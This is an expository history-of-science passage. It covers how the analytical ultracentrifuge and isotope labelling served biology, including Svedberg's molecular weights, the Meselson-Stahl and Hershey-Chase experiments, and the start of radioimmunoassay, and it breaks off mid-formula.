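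### From a moving boundary to a molecular weight

Svedberg's instrument was an analytical ultracentrifuge, which lets its user observe the sample while it spins. The sample sits near the edge of the rotor in a small cell with transparent windows. Each time the cell passes a lamp, light shines through it to a camera. At first the protein is evenly spread and absorbs light along the whole length of the cell. As the molecules move outward, they leave clear liquid behind, and successive photographs show the boundary between clear liquid and protein moving towards the rim. Many later instruments had schlieren optics, which detect changes in how strongly the liquid bends light and show a boundary as a peak.

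The speed of the boundary depends on three forces. Take a molecule of mass m at a distance r from the axis, in a rotor turning at ω radians per second. The centrifugal force on it is mω²r. The surrounding liquid buoys it up, which here means inward, with a force of mvρω²r, where v is the volume that a gram of the protein occupies in solution and ρ is the density of the liquid. Friction is proportional to the molecule's speed u, and comes to fu, where f is a friction coefficient. The molecule settles almost at once to the speed at which these forces balance:

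m(1 − vρ)ω²r = fu

Dividing the speed by the acceleration ω²r gives a number that does not depend on how fast the rotor turns, the sedimentation coefficient s:

s = u / (ω²r) = m(1 − vρ) / f

The photographs supply s directly, since the logarithm of the boundary's distance from the axis rises steadily with time, at a rate of sω². But s alone does not give the mass, because f depends on the molecule's shape as well as its size, and a long thin molecule meets more resistance than a compact one of the same weight. Svedberg could eliminate f with a result of Einstein's. The diffusion coefficient D, which measures how quickly random motion spreads molecules out, equals kT/f, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. An experimenter can measure D by watching a sharp boundary blur. Substituting for f, and multiplying by the number of molecules in a mole, gives

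M = sRT / (D(1 − vρ))

where M is the mass of a mole of the protein and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin.

For haemoglobin in water at 20 °C, s is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, D is 6.9 × 10⁻¹¹ m²/s, v is 0.749 cm³/g, ρ is 0.998 g/cm³ and T is 293 kelvin. Then sRT is 1.096 × 10⁻⁹, 1 − vρ is 0.2525, and D(1 − vρ) is 1.742 × 10⁻¹¹. Dividing sRT by D(1 − vρ) gives 62.9 kilograms per mole, or a molecular weight of about 63,000. The modern value is about 64,500. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* of 1926 put it at approximately 67,000. A value of v that is 1 per cent too high makes M about 3 per cent too high, because v enters through a difference between two similar numbers.

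The rotor has to turn fast enough to move the molecules before diffusion blurs the boundary. On the same figures, a haemoglobin boundary that starts 6 centimetres from the axis moves about 4 millimetres in the first hour at 60,000 revolutions per minute. Under gravity alone it would take some 28 years to go that far, and diffusion would wipe it out long before then.

Many biochemists measured only s and named proteins after it, such as the 7S and 11S proteins in seeds. The S stands for a svedberg, or 10⁻¹³ seconds. *Assessing sedimentation equilibrium profiles in analytical ultracentrifugation experiments on macromolecules* points out that these numbers rank molecules by size but do not give an absolute weight unless somebody also measures D.

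Svedberg and his student Robin Fåhraeus soon found a way to avoid the problem of friction. If the rotor turns more slowly, for long enough, the molecules drifting outward come into balance with those diffusing back, and the concentration stops changing. Nothing is moving on average, so friction drops out. If c₁ and c₂ are the concentrations at distances r₁ and r₂, then

M = 2RT ln(c₂/c₁) / [(1 − vρ) ω² (r₂² − r₁²)]

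At 10,000 revolutions per minute, for example, a protein with a weight of 67,000 and haemoglobin's value of v ends up about eleven times as concentrated at 6.5 centimetres from the axis as at 6 centimetres. Svedberg used this method to determine the weights he reported in 1926.

Both formulas are part of the theory of the instrument. They come from mechanics and diffusion theory, and they hold for gold particles as well as proteins.

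### One weight per protein, and a law that failed

Svedberg came to proteins from the study of colloids and did not set out to overturn the colloid view. According to Chemistry World's *The innovation that led to a Nobel prize*, he had been convinced since 1908 that the particles in a metal colloid varied in size, and he wanted a centrifuge to measure the range. In October 1924 he left Fåhraeus in charge of a run with haemoglobin and went home. Fåhraeus telephoned him in the middle of the night, shouting "I see a dawn!", because light had begun to pass through the part of the cell that the protein was leaving.

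The haemoglobin moved as a single substance. If its particles had been loose aggregates of every size, the large ones would have moved faster than the small ones and blurred the boundary. The equilibrium method provides a separate check. Plotting the logarithm of the concentration against r² gives a straight line for molecules of one weight and an upward curve for a mixture, because the heavier particles collect towards the outside. Aggregates with no fixed composition would be unlikely to pass either test.

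This was strong evidence that the molecules were alike, but it did not show what held them together. Beckman Coulter's *A spin through Sweden in the ’20s*, part of a history of the instrument by the company that now makes it, credits Svedberg with effectively proving that proteins are large molecules joined by covalent bonds, the strong bonds within ordinary molecules. A centrifuge cannot show that, because haemoglobin also gives one sharp boundary, even though no covalent bonds join its four chains to each other. The measurements did rule out an aggregate of no fixed size. Olby remarks that, more generally, the molecular view replaced the colloid tradition only by using techniques that the tradition's own biophysicists had developed.

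Svedberg also thought the weights followed a pattern. He concluded that every protein was built from standard units weighing about 17,500 each, so its weight was a whole multiple of that number. Some of the best-known proteins came close. Myoglobin weighs about 17,000, or roughly one unit, and haemoglobin, at the 67,000 given in the Nobel speech, is within 5 per cent of four units. Haemoglobin has four chains of nearly equal size, so the idea of subunits was right in this case.

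As a law for all proteins, however, it was much too easy to satisfy. If a measured weight may be wrong by 5 per cent, the possible error for a protein of ten units is half a unit in either direction, so any weight about that large or larger will agree with some multiple. Only small proteins provided a proper test of the law, and there it failed. Egg albumin weighs about 43,000, or roughly two and a half units. Insulin, whose amino acid sequence chemists had determined by the mid-1950s, weighs about 5,700, or a third of a unit.

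No single experiment seems to have refuted the law. Svedberg's group later examined hundreds of proteins, according to EBSCO's encyclopaedia, and as more weights came in and the methods improved, the exceptions became harder to explain away. Amino acid sequences then removed the reason to expect a standard size, since a chain that a gene specifies one amino acid at a time can be any length. Biochemists dropped the law but kept the ultracentrifuge and the equations for interpreting its measurements. This is one of the clearest examples from the period of a tool outlasting a theory of what it was used to study, though the theory came from a physical chemist looking for regularities in his own data, not from physics.

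### Oil, air and electricity

Svedberg sketched his first ultracentrifuge in 1923 on the way to a visiting post at the University of Wisconsin. An electric motor drove it at up to 20,000 revolutions per minute. Back in Uppsala he built faster machines with solid rotors driven by jets of oil. The rotors spun in low-pressure hydrogen, which drags on them less than air does. Friction with the gas heats the rotor, and uneven heating sets up currents that destroy the boundary.

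By 1936 the design was very large and very expensive. TIME's *Science* (1936) describes one at the Du Pont company's laboratories in Delaware, in an underground room that it compares to the inside of a submarine. The rotor was a seven-inch disc that ran at 60,000 revolutions per minute, producing a force 250,000 times gravity at the cell. It took 45 minutes to reach that speed and another 45 to slow down. A steel shell five inches thick surrounded it in case it burst. Du Pont wanted the machine as much for the giant molecules in rubber, silk and plastics as for proteins. When a Stockholm firm began selling the Svedberg design a few years later, it charged $20,000 and found few buyers.

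The American machines started from a different problem. In 1925 Henriot and Huguenard found that jets of compressed air could both support and spin a small cone without bearings. They reported 660,000 revolutions per minute with a rotor less than 12 millimetres across. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, mounted a mirror on one of these spinning tops and used it to photograph electric sparks. He then tried hollow tops as centrifuges.

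Bauer and Pickels (1937), in *An Improved Air-Driven Type of Ultracentrifuge for Molecular Sedimentation*, explain why this did not work well for biology. Virus research needed larger rotors, and in open air a rotor 20 centimetres across would not go above 16,000 revolutions per minute however much air they used. Because the force rises with the square of the speed, the rotor produced only about a fourteenth of the force it would have produced at 60,000. They also could not keep the temperature even. Beams and his former student Edward Pickels solved both problems by hanging the large rotor in a vacuum from a piano wire, which passed up through an oil seal to a small air turbine outside. With almost no air resistance, only the strength of the metal limited the rotor's speed.

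Pickels and the physician Johannes Bauer developed this drive at the Rockefeller Foundation's International Health Division, a different branch from Weaver's. They wanted one machine to concentrate viruses and another to measure them. For the measuring machine, they made an aluminium-alloy rotor on an ordinary lathe, adopted Svedberg's cell and optical system, and ran the rotor at 60,000 revolutions per minute for two or three hours at a time. They preferred the alloy partly because alloy rotors were less dangerous than steel ones when they exploded.

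Much of the easily available information on the sale of these machines comes from Beckman Coulter, whose account leads from Svedberg to the company's own products and is careless in places. The company says the 1923 machine reached 900,000 times gravity at 42,000 revolutions per minute, which would have required a rotor with a radius of nearly half a metre. Beckman Coulter's *The 1930s* dates the air-driven top to that decade, though Bauer and Pickels cite a 1925 paper on it.

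Historians describe a less linear development. *Two ultracentrifuges* (Elzen, 1986) compares two machines that emerged somewhat independently, and argues that their designs differed because the researchers involved saw different things in them. The 1937 paper fits this fairly well. Svedberg had built an instrument for measuring colloids, Beams had built a way to spin things extremely fast, and the virus researchers needed a separator as much as a measuring instrument. But the paper also shows that the independence was limited, since the New York machine combined the American drive with the Swedish optics. *A Fresh Look at Instrumentation* (Joerges and Shinn, 2001) credits Beams with developing the modern ultracentrifuge and describes him as hard to classify, because he chaired a physics department for many years but also sponsored two firms and advised four others.

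Few laboratories could use an ultracentrifuge before the Second World War. Du Pont had one by 1936 and Bauer and Pickels had theirs by 1937, so the claim in *From Oil-Turbine to Model E* (Creeth, 2010) that the experiments were possible only at Uppsala in the 1930s is not quite true. The Science Museum Group's *Svedberg Ultracentrifuge, 1936, with Optical System and Control Gear* came from the Lister Institute, a British centre for medical research.

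The ultracentrifuge came into wider use with an electric model. Pickels and a partner founded Spinco, and in 1947 they brought out the Model E, which they intended to be foolproof. Beckman Coulter's *AUC becomes "foolproof" in the '40s* reports that they sold seven in the first year, at $13,200 each, and that the company moved towards bankruptcy. A simpler machine, the Model L, rescued it. The Model L had no optics and only separated samples, cost a quarter as much, and was supposed to be "as easy to operate as a washing machine". The Institute for Research in Biomedicine displays one built in 1955 with the serial number 554. If Spinco numbered them from one, it had made several hundred Model Ls within about eight years.

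Sales of the Model E then picked up. According to Beckman Coulter's *The ’50s to the ’70s*, Spinco had sold 70 by 1951, and more than four times as many were in use before the end of the decade. Arnold Beckman's instrument company bought Spinco in 1954, or on 1 January 1955 according to the Science History Institute's *Beckman Model E Ultracentrifuge Rotor*. Beckman Coulter also cites a textbook's rough estimate that there were 2,000 analytical ultracentrifuges worldwide by 1980. More than twenty years passed between Svedberg's haemoglobin run and a machine that an ordinary department could order from a catalogue, and demand for separating molecules, rather than weighing them, kept the manufacturer in business.

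Creeth recalls that the Model E and the oil-turbine machine at first gave different sedimentation coefficients for the same substances. The cause was uncertainty about the rotor's temperature. Near room temperature, water becomes about 2 per cent less viscous with each degree of warming, so if a rotor is two degrees warmer than its user believes, every sedimentation coefficient comes out about 4 or 5 per cent too high. If there had been only one kind of machine, nobody would have had much reason to look for the error.

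Much of the everyday work was checking purity. A single boundary was good evidence that a preparation contained one protein and nothing of a different size. In Creeth's example, a run had shown that a DNA sample was free of protein, so the chemists studying it could attribute its viscosity and its behaviour with acids and alkalis to hydrogen bonds between the bases, a finding that later proved critical. *The Svedberg Lecture 2017. From nano to micro* adds that the ultracentrifuge gave the first reliable molecular weights for DNA.

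The analytical ultracentrifuge went out of fashion in the 1980s, after a fast and cheap form of gel electrophoresis had replaced it for checking purity. *Analytical Ultracentrifugation in Aotearoa* recounts this change in New Zealand, where most institutions had once had one of the machines. In *Analytical Ultracentrifuges*, Hoke reports that some people in the field blamed manufacturers for hardly changing the design since the 1960s, while others thought biologists had stopped asking quantitative questions. A redesigned instrument later revived interest.

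### Heavy DNA in a density gradient

Watson and Crick's model of DNA suggested how a cell might copy the molecule. The two chains separate, and the pairing rules let each serve as a template for a new partner. Each daughter molecule would then have one old chain and one new one (semiconservative copying). In 1953 this was a guess. The cell might instead leave the original double helix intact and make a new one beside it (conservative copying), or break the chains and rebuild them with alternating old and new stretches (dispersive copying).

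To choose between these schemes, Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl of the California Institute of Technology needed to tell old DNA from new. Others had tried radioactive labels. Meselson and Stahl instead made the old DNA heavier, as they described in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli* (1958). They grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* on a nitrogen compound that contained the isotope nitrogen-15 rather than the usual nitrogen-14. After 14 generations, practically all of the nitrogen in the bacteria's DNA was nitrogen-15.

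Heavy nitrogen makes DNA only slightly denser. Each link in a DNA chain contains on average just under four nitrogen atoms, and in a caesium salt solution it weighs about 440 units with its caesium ion. One extra unit for each nitrogen atom adds roughly 0.8 per cent. DNA has a density of about 1.71 g/cm³ in such a solution, so the heavy form should be about 0.014 g/cm³ denser, which is the difference Meselson and Stahl measured.

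Meselson and Stahl separated heavy and light DNA by a new method that follows from the sedimentation equation. The factor 1 − vρ is positive for a protein in water, so the protein moves outward. The factor is smaller in a denser liquid, and when the density ρ equals 1/v it is zero and the molecule has no tendency to move either way. They added DNA to a strong solution of caesium chloride and spun it for 20 hours at 44,770 revolutions per minute, or 140,000 times gravity. The salt drifts outward and diffuses back until it forms a steady gradient, with the liquid getting denser towards the rim. DNA from anywhere in the centrifuge cell moves to the level where the liquid's density matches its own and collects there in a narrow band. Heavy and light DNA form two bands, which at this speed lie about a millimetre apart.

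The Meselson-Stahl experiment needed an analytical ultracentrifuge, as Memorial University's *Analytical Ultracentrifugation* points out, though genetics textbooks usually draw it with test tubes in an ordinary laboratory centrifuge. Meselson and Stahl used a Spinco Model E and photographed the bands in ultraviolet light, which DNA absorbs, while the rotor was turning.

They added a tenfold excess of ordinary nitrogen to the steadily growing bacteria, so that all new DNA would be light. They took samples just before the change and at intervals for about four generations of some 50 minutes each. They chilled each sample, burst the cells with detergent and put a hundredth of a millilitre of the resulting mixture straight into the caesium chloride. They did not need to purify the DNA first, because it formed its bands well away from everything else in the cell.

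The schemes predict different bands. "Hybrid" here means DNA of which half the nitrogen is heavy.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | ½ heavy, ½ light | ¼ heavy, ¾ light | ⅛ heavy, ⅞ light |
| Semiconservative | all hybrid | ½ hybrid, ½ light | ¼ hybrid, ¾ light |
| Dispersive | one band, half heavy | one band, a quarter heavy | one band, an eighth heavy |
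| Observed | hybrid only | hybrid and light in equal amounts | hybrid and light only |

After one generation, the heavy band had gone and a single band lay between the heavy and light positions. This ruled out conservative copying, which never produces a hybrid, but did not distinguish between the other two schemes. After the second generation, the hybrid band was still in the same place and a light band had appeared beside it. This ruled out dispersive copying, which would have spread the old material through all the molecules and shifted the single band towards the light position.

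The experiment was convincing largely because Meselson and Stahl could measure the position of the middle band precisely. They mixed DNA from the start of the experiment with DNA from 1.9 generations later, so that heavy, hybrid and light bands all appeared in one centrifuge cell. The hybrid band lay 50 ± 2 per cent of the way between the other two. The intermediate samples also supported the result. Before one generation had passed, the heavy band was fading while the hybrid band grew, and no light DNA had yet appeared.

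This result bears on the claim that physics gave biology tools but not theories. Watson and Crick's copying scheme was a general account of how genes reproduce. It predicted a fact that nobody had observed, and biologists kept it. But the scheme rested on the chemistry of base pairing, so it is hard to count as a theory that physics supplied. The tool also wasn't ready for this experiment as sold. Spinco had been selling the Model E for a decade, mostly to people who used it to watch boundaries move. Meselson and Stahl had to develop the density gradient before they could use the machine to answer their question, and they did so because they had competing hypotheses that predicted different densities.

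They stated their conclusion more cautiously than most later writers have. They wrote that the nitrogen in a DNA molecule is divided between two "subunits" that survive copying intact, but said they had not shown that the subunits were the two chains of the double helix. To find out more, they heated hybrid DNA to 100 °C for half an hour. Two new bands replaced the hybrid band, in equal amounts, each with about half the original molecular weight. One matched heated heavy DNA and the other heated light DNA. So each subunit was a continuous piece, either all old or all new, which ruled out Max Delbrück's proposal that the chains break and rejoin during copying. Delbrück submitted the paper to the journal for them.

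Other researchers had found that heating DNA from salmon sperm made it collapse without reducing its molecular weight, and Meselson and Stahl got the same result in their centrifuge. This kept them from concluding that each subunit of bacterial DNA was a single chain. Either the salmon's subunits held together more tightly than the bacterium's, or the bacterial molecule was more complicated than Watson and Crick's model allowed, perhaps with four chains instead of two. Later work showed that bacterial DNA has two chains and that each subunit is one of them.

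## Isotope labelling: following atoms through living things

The nitrogen-15 that made Meselson and Stahl's DNA heavy was an isotope label, an atom of unusual mass or radioactivity that experimenters put into a molecule so they can follow it. (Isotopes are forms of one element whose nuclei contain different numbers of neutrons.) By 1958 biologists had been using such labels for more than twenty years. In the 1930s biochemists used them to discover that an adult animal constantly replaces its own tissues, and in 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used them to test whether genes consist of DNA. Physicists and physical chemists supplied the isotopes and the means of detecting them, but biochemists and biologists worked out most of the ways to study life with them.

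### Telling apart atoms of the same element

An atom's chemistry depends on its electrons, and all isotopes of an element have the same number of electrons, so a cell handles a labelled atom almost exactly as it handles an ordinary one. The Hungarian chemist George de Hevesy saw how useful this could be after he failed to extract a radioactive substance from a large stock of ordinary lead. According to *Production scheme for diagnostic-therapeutic radioisotopes by accelerator neutrons*, the physicist Ernest Rutherford had given him the task. No chemical method worked, because the substance was an isotope of lead, lead-210. Hevesy realised that this meant a trace of lead-210 would go wherever the lead went, and its radiation would show where that was. He published the idea in 1913 and later followed lead from the soil into the different parts of bean plants. The radiation let him detect amounts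 of lead too small to poison the plants.

Researchers detect stable isotopes by their mass, usually with a mass spectrometer. The instrument gives each molecule an electric charge q, accelerates it through a voltage V and sends it through a magnetic field B, which bends its path into a curve of radius

r = (1/B) √(2mV/q)

A molecule of nitrogen gas with one atom of nitrogen-15 has a mass of 29 instead of 28, so it follows a curve 1.8 per cent wider and lands in a different place. Comparing the two streams gives the proportion of nitrogen-15. About 0.37 per cent of natural nitrogen is nitrogen-15, so experimenters look for an excess over that. If an animal eats an amino acid with an excess of 10 percentage points, and its liver protein later has an excess of 0.1 percentage points, then 1 per cent of the nitrogen in the protein came from that amino acid. Early workers had a simpler method for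 deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. They burned the sample and measured the density of the water it gave off. If 1 per cent of the hydrogen is deuterium, the water is about 0.1 per cent denser than usual.

A Geiger counter or similar device detects radioactive isotopes by counting their decays. A sample of N radioactive atoms produces λN decays per unit of time, where λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay. A short half-life therefore makes a label very sensitive. About 30 million atoms of phosphorus-32, which weigh less than two millionths of a billionth of a gram, give a thousand decays a minute. The same count from carbon-14 takes more than four trillion atoms. But an experimenter loses half the phosphorus-32 every two weeks.

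| Label | Means of detection | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Deuterium (hydrogen-2) | mass or density | stable |
| Nitrogen-15 | mass | stable |
| Tritium (hydrogen-3) | counting | 12.3 years |
| Carbon-14 | counting | 5,730 years |
| Sulphur-35 | counting | 87 days |
| Phosphorus-32 | counting | 14.3 days |
| Iodine-131 | counting | 8 days |

The isotopes also differ in the energy of the electrons they emit. According to *Detection, Quantification, and Microlocalisation of Targets of Pesticides*, electrons from phosphorus-32 have up to ten times the energy of those from sulphur-35, and users need a centimetre of perspex for shielding. *Importance of Radioactive Labelling to Elucidate Inositol Polyphosphate Signalling* warns that tritium's electrons are too weak for a Geiger counter to detect.

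The method assumes that the label does not disturb the process being followed, which is only approximately true. Nitrogen-15 is 7 per cent heavier than ordinary nitrogen, but deuterium is twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen, and some reactions that break a carbon-deuterium bond are several times slower than the same reactions with ordinary hydrogen. *Stable isotopes*, a review of their safety in nutrition research, reports harm from deuterium only at enrichments far above those needed for tracer studies, and none from nitrogen-15.

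A label's location is also easy to misread. *The XXXVIII Long Fox Memorial Lecture* describes an embryo that had taken up phosphorus-32. When its tissue lay against photographic film, the brain darkened the film strongly. Living cells contain less phosphorus than bone does, but these cells were exchanging theirs quickly. A tracer measures how fast atoms arrive and leave, so a tissue that is full of an element but rarely renews it can appear to contain almost none.

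### Schoenheimer and the turnover of the body

Before the 1930s, physiologists tended to think of the body as an engine and food as its fuel. *Intracellular Protein Degradation* describes this view, in which the body's own proteins were stable parts that suffered only minor "wear and tear". The view was hard to test because an amino acid from yesterday's dinner is identical to one that has been in the liver for a year.

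Hevesy found in 1935 that even the phosphorus in an animal's bones exchanges with phosphorus from its food. Rudolf Schoenheimer, a biochemist who had escaped from Germany to Columbia University in New York, took isotope labelling much further. David Rittenberg joined him there, having just taken his doctorate in the laboratory of Harold Urey, the Columbia chemist who discovered deuterium. Weaver's division was supporting their work on food and heavy isotopes in 1938.

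They began by feeding mice linseed oil labelled with deuterium, according to *Principles of stable isotope research*. Much of the deuterium went into the animals' fat stores. If the mice had burned the oil straight away, it would soon have turned up in their body water instead. The mice were not getting fatter, so their stores must have been losing old fat as they took in new. Within a few years the group had published 14 papers on deuterium as a tracer, as *Historical and contemporary stable isotope tracer approaches to studying mammalian protein metabolism* recounts.

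To follow protein, Schoenheimer's chemists needed to label nitrogen. Its longest-lived radioactive isotope has a half-life of only ten minutes, so they used the stable isotope nitrogen-15, which Urey had found a way to concentrate. They built it into amino acids, which they fed to adult rats of steady weight. When the amino acid was tyrosine, only about half the labelled nitrogen came out in the urine, whereas nearly all of it should have if food protein were only fuel. Most of the rest was in the proteins of the rats' tissues, and since the rats were not gaining protein, an equal amount of old nitrogen must have left.

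This result could also mean that the old proteins had swapped some nitrogen atoms and otherwise stayed as they were. The body was clearly moving nitrogen between amino acids, because the label turned up in almost every amino acid in the rats' proteins, not only in the one they had eaten. To check whether only nitrogen had been swapped, the group made leucine labelled with both nitrogen-15 and deuterium, the deuterium being attached to the carbon chain. Leucine from the rats' proteins later contained both labels, so the proteins had taken in whole amino acids.

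Schoenheimer concluded in his posthumous book that "all constituents of living matter are in a steady state of rapid flux" (quoted in *Tracing metabolic flux in vivo*). This went beyond his evidence, because his experiments could not distinguish cells that renew their own proteins from cells that die and are replaced. In 1955 Jacques Monod and two colleagues labelled bacterial proteins with sulphur-35, found hardly any turnover in growing bacteria, and suggested that dying cells might explain the results in mammals. Schoenheimer turned out to be largely right, as biochemists later discovered the machinery that living cells use to break down their own proteins.

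A biochemist used experiments to reach a general account of living matter, in which the body is in constant flux. Physical chemistry provided the heavy atoms and a way to measure them. The double label, which ruled out the main alternative, required organic chemistry and some knowledge of what cells do to amino acids.

### From cyclotrons to reactors

Few laboratories could get radioactive isotopes before the Second World War. Distillations' *Life and Death* describes how Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron at Berkeley produced sodium-24, iron-59 and other isotopes almost to order in the 1930s. The quantities were small, and the few scientists in the field shared them as gifts. Lawrence sent some to Hevesy in Europe, according to Creager's *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (2009).

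The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, greatly increased the supply of isotopes. In 1943 its engineers built a reactor called X-10 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as a pilot plant for making plutonium. They then realised that the full-size plants would need water cooling, so the air-cooled X-10 was no longer a good model for them. But it was very good at making isotopes. Neutrons in the core turn sulphur into phosphorus-32 and nitrogen into carbon-14, and chemists can separate the product because it is a different element from the starting material. On 2 August 1946, the day after President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the project's staff handed over the first shipment in front of the reactor, with dozens of reporters watching.

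Foreign biologists had to wait another year. By the middle of 1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled requests from abroad, 73 of them for medical research and treatment, while biologists in Britain made do with tiny amounts from the cyclotron at the Cavendish Laboratory. The new Atomic Energy Commission hesitated because it feared losing a military advantage. That August it voted four to one to allow exports, partly because a Canadian reactor had started up and might supply the same customers. By the end of 1948 it had sent 356 shipments abroad, including 62 to Sweden and 58 to England.

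Isotope shipments within the United States grew so quickly that carriers needed a common set of safety rules. Evans (1949), in *Shipping radioactive substances*, reported well over 300 shipments a month from Oak Ridge, about six times as many as two years earlier. Physics Today's *Isotopes* (1952) reported more than 18,900 radioactive shipments within the United States in five years, and 1,100 to other countries. *Life Atomic* (Creager, 2013), the main history of the subject, gives a total of nearly 64,000 by 1955, so about two-thirds of the shipments went out after those first five years.

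Hospitals took much of the early supply of isotopes, using radioactive iodine to test the thyroid and radioactive phosphorus to treat tumours, and farms and factories used isotopes too. But the reactor also made isotopes an ordinary laboratory purchase, and biochemists soon found uses for them, especially carbon-14. At Berkeley, Melvin Calvin's group used it to work out how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar. They gave algae radioactive carbon dioxide for a few seconds, killed them in alcohol and separated their contents by chromatography. After the shortest exposures, most of the radioactivity was in one compound, which had to be an early product, and longer exposures revealed the later steps. Other biochemists used radioactive amino acids to decipher the genetic code.

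### Why phosphorus tracing had not identified the gene

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. The phage T2 infects *E. coli* and is roughly half protein and half DNA by weight. Less than half an hour after infection, the bacterium bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages, so something that enters from the parent must determine their traits. DNA contains phosphorus and no sulphur, while proteins contain some sulphur and usually very little phosphorus. It seemed that researchers could therefore label either the DNA or the protein and see which the offspring inherited.

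The first attempts used phosphorus-32, and the results were hard to interpret. *The Transfer of Radioactive Phosphorus From Parental to Progeny Phage* (Maaløe and Watson, 1951) reported that between a third and a half of the parents' phosphorus reached the next generation. (This was James Watson of the double helix, then working in Copenhagen.) The offspring might have inherited pieces of the parents' DNA, or the bacterium might have broken that DNA down and used its phosphorus as raw material, just as it used phosphorus from the growth medium.

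Another possibility was that only part of the phage's DNA was genetic, and that the offspring inherited all of that part and none of the rest. In that case all the label in the first generation would be in the genetic part, and the second generation should inherit nearly all of it. Maaløe and Watson grew a second generation, and it inherited about the same proportion of the label as the first had. This was evidence against a special genetic fraction, but it did not show what the transferred phosphorus was doing.

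Creager concludes in *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group* that the early tracing experiments failed to explain how phages pass on their material and unexpectedly led to a different line of research. In *The mortality of bacteriophage containing assimilated radioactive phosphorus*, Hershey, Kamen and colleagues (1951) found that highly radioactive phages of a related type, T4, gradually stopped being infectious in storage. When a phosphorus-32 atom decays, it becomes sulphur, which breaks the DNA chain it belongs to. About one decay in twelve killed the phage, and the electrons from the decays did almost none of the damage.

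A T4 phage has about 340,000 phosphorus atoms. If one in 10,000 is radioactive phosphorus-32, the phage has 34 radioactive atoms, and 17 of them decay in the first two weeks. One decay in twelve is lethal, so there are 1.4 lethal decays per phage on average, and only about a quarter of the phages survive. Phosphorus-32 is therefore a harmless label only when an experimenter uses little of it or works fast. Phage researchers spent much of the mid-1950s on "suicide experiments", which used this damage to study the DNA.

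### The blender experiment

Electron micrographs suggested a better experiment. Thomas Anderson's high-magnification photographs, which Harvard University gives as the background to that experiment, showed that phages had a head and a tail and attached to the outside of bacteria. Researchers could also burst phages by moving them suddenly from strong salt solution into water, which left empty "ghosts". In 1951 Roger Herriott reported that ghosts without nucleic acid could still act on bacteria. Anderson later recalled discussing with Hershey the "wildly comical" possibility that only the phage's DNA entered the cell. Phage workers could now ask which part of the phage stayed outside, a question that earlier tracing experiments had not addressed.

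In *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, Hershey and Chase (1952) first used chemistry to check how the phage T2 was built. When they burst labelled phage, nearly all the sulphur stayed with the empty coats, which could still stick to bacteria, and nearly all the DNA went into solution. An enzyme that digests DNA could not reach the DNA inside an intact phage, so the protein evidently formed a protective shell around it.

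For the main experiment, Hershey and Chase grew one batch of phages in bacteria fed sulphur-35, which labelled the phages' protein, and another in bacteria fed phosphorus-32, which labelled their DNA. They let each batch attach to unlabelled bacteria, then churned the mixture in a Waring blender, which tore material off the surface of the cells. In a centrifuge, the bacteria collect at the bottom and the torn-off material stays in the liquid, so the radioactivity of each can be measured separately.

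| | Sulphur-35 (protein) | Phosphorus-32 (DNA) |
|---|---|---|
| Released from the cells by the blender | 75 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Passed from parent phages to offspring | less than 1 per cent | 30 per cent or more |

The churned bacteria could still produce new phages, so whatever the infection needed was already inside them.

The separation was incomplete, as a quarter of the sulphur stayed with the bacteria. If T2 is half protein and half DNA, the bacteria kept about three parts of phage protein for every ten parts of phage DNA. Avery's DNA from 1944 contained far less protein, and sceptics had still suspected that the remaining trace caused its effect.

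The figure for the offspring is stronger evidence against protein. If the sulphur left with the bacteria had been part of the phages' genes, some of it should have reached the next generation, as the phosphorus did. Hardly any did, so that sulphur probably came from empty coats that the blender had failed to remove. But sulphur-35 cannot label a protein that contains no sulphur, and Hershey and Chase said they had not determined whether sulphur-free material other than DNA entered the cell.

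Hershey and Chase drew cautious conclusions. They wrote that the protein coat protects the DNA and injects it into the cell, and "probably has no function" in the growth of phage inside. The DNA, they wrote, "has some function", and they warned against drawing further chemical conclusions. Later accounts make much stronger claims. According to Distillations, the experiment showed that DNA and not protein carries genetic information, and *Rage against the mean*, which is about measuring phages one at a time, calls the experiment proof of this. The same article notes that all such experiments measure the total label from every phage in the flask, so they cannot show how individual phages differ.

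According to *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I*, T4 injects several internal proteins along with its DNA, and most if not all phages inject some protein. Hershey knew that some proteins were packed in with the DNA. T4's internal proteins are not essential to the phage, and biologists have since confirmed in many other ways that DNA carries the genes. But the blender experiment could not have established this alone. It persuaded people partly because Avery and Chargaff had already made DNA a plausible candidate, and because the double helix followed within months.

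The experiment is mixed evidence about the role of tools. It needed isotopes from nuclear physics and Anderson's micrographs, without which there was little reason to put infected bacteria in a blender. But it also relied on Hershey's knowledge, as a bacteriologist, of how phages grow, and no physicist's theory of the gene predicted the percentages.

### Radioimmunoassay

The most widely used descendant of these methods in medicine came from a physicist, Rosalyn Yalow. *Heroes in endocrinology* relates that she worked as Schoenheimer's secretary before she studied physics. She earned a doctorate in nuclear physics in 1945 and joined the Veterans Administration hospital in the Bronx part-time in 1948, where she later worked with the physician Solomon Berson.

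Doctors had been treating diabetes with insulin since the early 1920s, but blood contains so little of it that nobody could measure it there until 1959, according to *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty*. Yalow and Berson were at first studying how fast insulin disappeared, not looking for a way to measure it. They injected people with insulin labelled with iodine-131 and found that it stayed in the blood longer in patients who had already been taking insulin. Those patients had made antibodies against the animal insulin in their injections, and these bound the labelled insulin. Many immunologists thought insulin was too small to provoke antibodies, and Yalow and Berson had to remove "antibody" from their paper's title to get it published.

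They then used the antibodies to measure insulin. The procedure, radioimmunoassay, starts with a fixed amount of antibody and a fixed amount of labelled insulin. The patient's own insulin competes with the labelled insulin for places on the antibody, so the more insulin there is in the blood sample, the less radioactivity ends up bound. In the simplest case, where the antibody binds both equally well and every place fills up,

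fraction of labelled insulin bound = S / (L + U)

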